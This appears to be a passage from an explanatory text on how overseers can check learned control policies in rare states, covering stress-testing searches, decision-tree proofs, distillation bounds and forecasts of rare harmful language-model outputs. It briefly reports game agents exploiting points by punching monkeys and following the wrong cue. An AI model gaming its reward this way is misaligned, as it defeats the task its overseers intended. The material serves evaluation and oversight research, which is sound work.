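The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so more probable sequences score higher. In the shop, a huge mistaken delivery might have a probability of 1 in 10,000, which scores −9.2. Three slow days in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10, together score −6.9. If both lead to an overfull shelf, the program gets a higher reward for the slow days. The third part of the reward depends on whether the program is getting closer to a failure.

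Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They had the software only in compiled form and could not inspect its internal state, so their search for near collisions controlled the seeds of the simulator's random numbers and returned to an earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. They counted a near collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters with equal computing time, random sampling found none.

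The 18% is not a failure rate, because the search was steering the aircraft towards each other. In almost 6 million randomly sampled encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about 1 in 5,700. The scores only rank failures by how probable they are in the simulator, and the simulator can be wrong. For example, it made some sudden manoeuvres too likely because it left out the early traffic alerts that make real pilots more careful.

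A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, simulated a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. They compared three search methods, none of which used information about how close the car had come to the pedestrian. In one version, two of the three found a collision. They then halved the length of each time step, so that the same scene took 100 steps instead of 50. Only one method, which stores promising points and explores onward from them, still found a collision. The car and the pedestrian started in the same places, so the other two methods failed because the search had become harder, not because the car had become safer.

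A readable policy could help by giving the search a target. Someone who has seen the shop's stock curve already knows that the orders above 35 units are strange. The search then only has to find the most likely way to fill the shelf, and it can use the current stock to measure progress. Without the curve, the search would have to find the strange orders too. The search also gives the reader an estimate of which route is most probable, which the curve doesn't show.

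Someone reading explanations may miss failures in which no single action looks wrong. In one of the aircraft encounters, the system told a pilot to climb. During the five seconds before the pilot responded, the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the climb began from below the other aircraft and led towards it. A search over whole sequences can find this kind of timing problem more easily than a person checking one state at a time.

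### Proving something about every state in a region

A proof can cover every state in a region, including those that no test or search has reached. Bastani and colleagues chose decision trees for VIPER partly because trees make such proofs practical. A tree divides the states into boxes and takes the same action throughout each box, so if the environment also follows simple equations, a program can check all the boxes at once.

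In a simplified version of Pong, a wall replaces the opponent, and the player loses if the ball reaches the bottom of the screen where the paddle isn't. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so it is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument then applies each time the ball returns, so the player never loses. A solver called Z3 searches for a starting state that breaks this claim. If none exists, the claim holds for every starting state in the upper half, however rarely it occurs in play.

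This check showed that the small tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The tree had only 31 nodes, so the researchers could look for the cause. They found a group of states in which it made a clearly poor move, and they added one rule at the top of the tree to replace that move. Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the player never loses. Making the paddle one unit longer also solved the problem.

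The proof depends on having the right equations for the game. The researchers had no such equations for the real Atari version of Pong, so they calculated only how far the inputs could change before the 769-node tree changed its action. At five randomly chosen states, this distance ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 units, and each calculation took less than three seconds. A leading tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

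Developers also choose how much a proof covers. For the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the researchers proved that a decision tree with a single test keeps the pole up. The proof covers only the first ten time steps, from starting positions close to upright, in a simplified version of the physics. An overseer who hears only that the controller is "proved safe" could easily assume that the proof covers much more.

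### When the proof is about a copy

If the tree is only a copy, the proof doesn't automatically apply to the network it was copied from. In the simplified Pong game, the original network did not have the tree's fault at the edge of the screen, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had other faults.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) tried to apply results about decision trees to the networks the trees were copied from. Their simulated drones search a 20-by-20 grid for three targets and exchange short coded messages. They copied each drone's network into a decision tree and used PRISM, which calculates the probability of events in a model with random elements. With five drones, the trees matched the networks in 97.9% of decisions. Each tree had about 1,800 tests, too many to read as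 a whole, so the researchers suggest extracting small parts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions.

The five-drone system met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The calculated chance of a collision was 0.3% per episode, against a limit of 1%. This is not a strict proof, even for the trees, because the researchers kept the calculation manageable by examining the drones in pairs and estimating the behaviour of the others from 1,000 recorded runs. They do not claim that their figures are guaranteed upper limits.

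They do prove a guaranteed limit for the step from tree to network. As long as the two choose the same actions, they have the same chance of a collision. After the first disagreement, anything could happen. If they disagree in a share ε of decisions, an episode of H steps contains a disagreement with probability at most H × ε, so

collision chance of the network ≤ collision chance of the tree + H × ε

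With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the right-hand side is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the limit is useless here, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. The tree would have to match the network in 99.9965% of decisions to guarantee that the network's probability stays below 1%.

The researchers therefore ran the networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2%, close to the 0.3% calculated for the trees. This is the best evidence that the safety result carries over, but it has the limits of any test. They also report that only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two squares. Those disagreements make up 0.15% of all decisions, or about one per drone in every three or four full-length episodes. Collisions are much rarer than that, so the location of the disagreements cannot establish whether the safety result carries over.

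One of their safety arguments also contains a mistake. For seven drones, they estimate that the chance of a collision is 0.41% and that errors in the recorded behaviour could raise it by as much as 1.68 percentage points. They say the total would remain well below 1%, but it could reach 2.09%.

An overseer of rare events should also check the starting positions. The 0.3% is an average over drones placed at random on the grid, so it could mean that every placement carries a small risk or that 0.3% of placements always lead to a collision. The researchers say that their results do not cover unusual starts, such as drones clustered together, but that their program can repeat the calculation for any set of starts the user specifies.

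### Regions where the action stays the same

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) describes an exact method for finding how far a policy's action in one state extends to the states around it, for policies with discrete states and actions. Starting from the chosen state, the program changes one feature at a time by one step and checks which action the policy takes. It continues outward from every state where the action is unchanged. This finds the connected region of states that share the action and the smallest changes that would produce a different one. The program only needs the policy's actions, so it also works for policies whose internal workings can't be interpreted.

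In a test on a simulated taxi, the fully trained policy chose to pick up the passenger when the taxi was next to them, and the region contained three states that differed only in the passenger's destination. A region this small makes sense because a pickup works only in the right place. In another state, the fully trained policy drove south, and the region contained 125 states. Halfway through training, the policy drove the wrong way from this same state, and the region contained only that state.

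The size of a region is a poor guide to a policy's quality unless the reader knows something about the task. Before training, the taxi drove into a wall in the pickup state, and the region for that action covered nine states. The region for the correct action later covered only three. Size also depends on how finely the actions are divided. The shop's additive policy changes its order by one unit whenever the stock changes by one, so on an ordinary evening its region is a single state, even though the policy works well.

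For the shop's tree, the region around 90 units is the whole box for stock above 28. Stock would have to fall to 28 before the order of 5 changed, so an overseer can conclude that a small counting error would not affect tonight's order. Like the box, the region doesn't show which part of it training reached. It can also include states that could never occur, as Elashkin and Grumberg point out.

### Pong when the opponent stands still

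The Pong agents followed their opponent's paddle rather than the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agents may prefer the paddle because the game draws the ball with a flicker, which makes it a less reliable guide. Anyone who had read the tree could predict that the agents would have trouble if the opponent stopped following the ball, which never happened in ordinary play.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested that case on agents trained with six different algorithms. They changed the game so that the opponent stands still while the ball moves towards the agent, which doesn't make the ball any harder to hit. Scores run from −21 to 21.

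| Training algorithm | Ordinary game | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |

Anyone choosing by scores in the ordinary game would have picked one of the first four, all of which collapsed in the altered game. The IMPALA agents scored only 9 in the ordinary game but were the only ones still winning in the altered one.

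The study used 17 games, including Pong, and most were altered to make them easier or to change only their appearance. More than 120 people played 15 of the games and did better on the altered version of 13, including Pong. The agents usually did much worse on the altered versions. In Kangaroo, for example, the researchers removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, which leaves a safe path to the joey. All six kinds of agent had scored more than 6,000 points in the ordinary game, but none scored more than 81 in the altered one. This fits the earlier finding that agents earn points by punching monkeys instead of climbing to the joey.

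When the games' rules were altered, tree policies lost less performance on average than the other agents, but they did badly in many of the games. A readable policy can still learn the wrong cue, but people have a chance to notice and correct it. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from their Pong agent's inputs and retrained it. The agent then scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible.

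In terms of the three factors, reading the Pong tree showed the policy's action in a state whose frequency was practically zero. The flaw did no harm in the standard game because the opponent always follows the ball. Only someone who knows where the policy will run can say whether the flaw will remain harmless.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model has no short rule to read, but an evaluator can use the probability it assigns to each possible output, even if that output never appears. Suppose a model is tested on 10,000 questions and gives a harmful answer a probability of at least 1 in a million on 100 of them, at least 1 in 100,000 on 10, and at least 1 in 10,000 on one. The model will most likely never produce the answer during the test. But if the pattern continues, it will give the answer a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 on about one question in 100,000, and a widely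 used model may receive many such questions.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to forecast how often such high-risk questions will occur after release, and its forecasts worked well even when the test set contained none. The choice of curve mattered a lot. A method based on the log-normal distribution, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, slightly underestimated the most extreme probabilities and so greatly underestimated how often high-risk questions would occur. This kind of forecasting could also help with readable policies that choose at random among actions, because a developer can calculate the exact probability of a bad action in each test state without waiting for the policy to take it.

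### What to ask for before relying on an explanation

An overseer who has to approve the shop's policy could ask the developer for the following:

1. **The running policy.** Does the explanation describe the program that will place the orders, or a copy? If it is a copy, where do the two disagree when the shelf is full?
2. **The full range of outputs.** What does the policy order at every stock level up to 100, after any caps and rounding?
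3. **The training record.** How many separate episodes reached a full shelf, and how late in training?
4. **An outside estimate of frequency.** How often do the supplier's own records show a double delivery? The simulator's figure only repeats what its designers assumed.
5. **Tests that start in the rare state.** How many independent runs began with a full shelf, and what happened over the following days?
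6. **A search that has passed a test of its own.** Can it find a fault that someone has planted in the policy on purpose? If not, its failure to find a real one means little.
7. **The conditions of any proof.** Which starting states, how many days and what assumptions about sales does it cover?

Some of these answers will be unavailable, especially the fourth, because a new shop may have no record of its supplier's mistakes. The overseer can still act on the second answer. If the policy orders 8 units when the shelf is nearly full, the developer can add a rule that blocks all orders when stock is above 80 units, much as Bastani and colleagues added a rule to their Pong tree. This removes that risk without an estimate of how often the shelf fills up. The developer should then repeat the tests, because the new rule changes which states the shop reaches.
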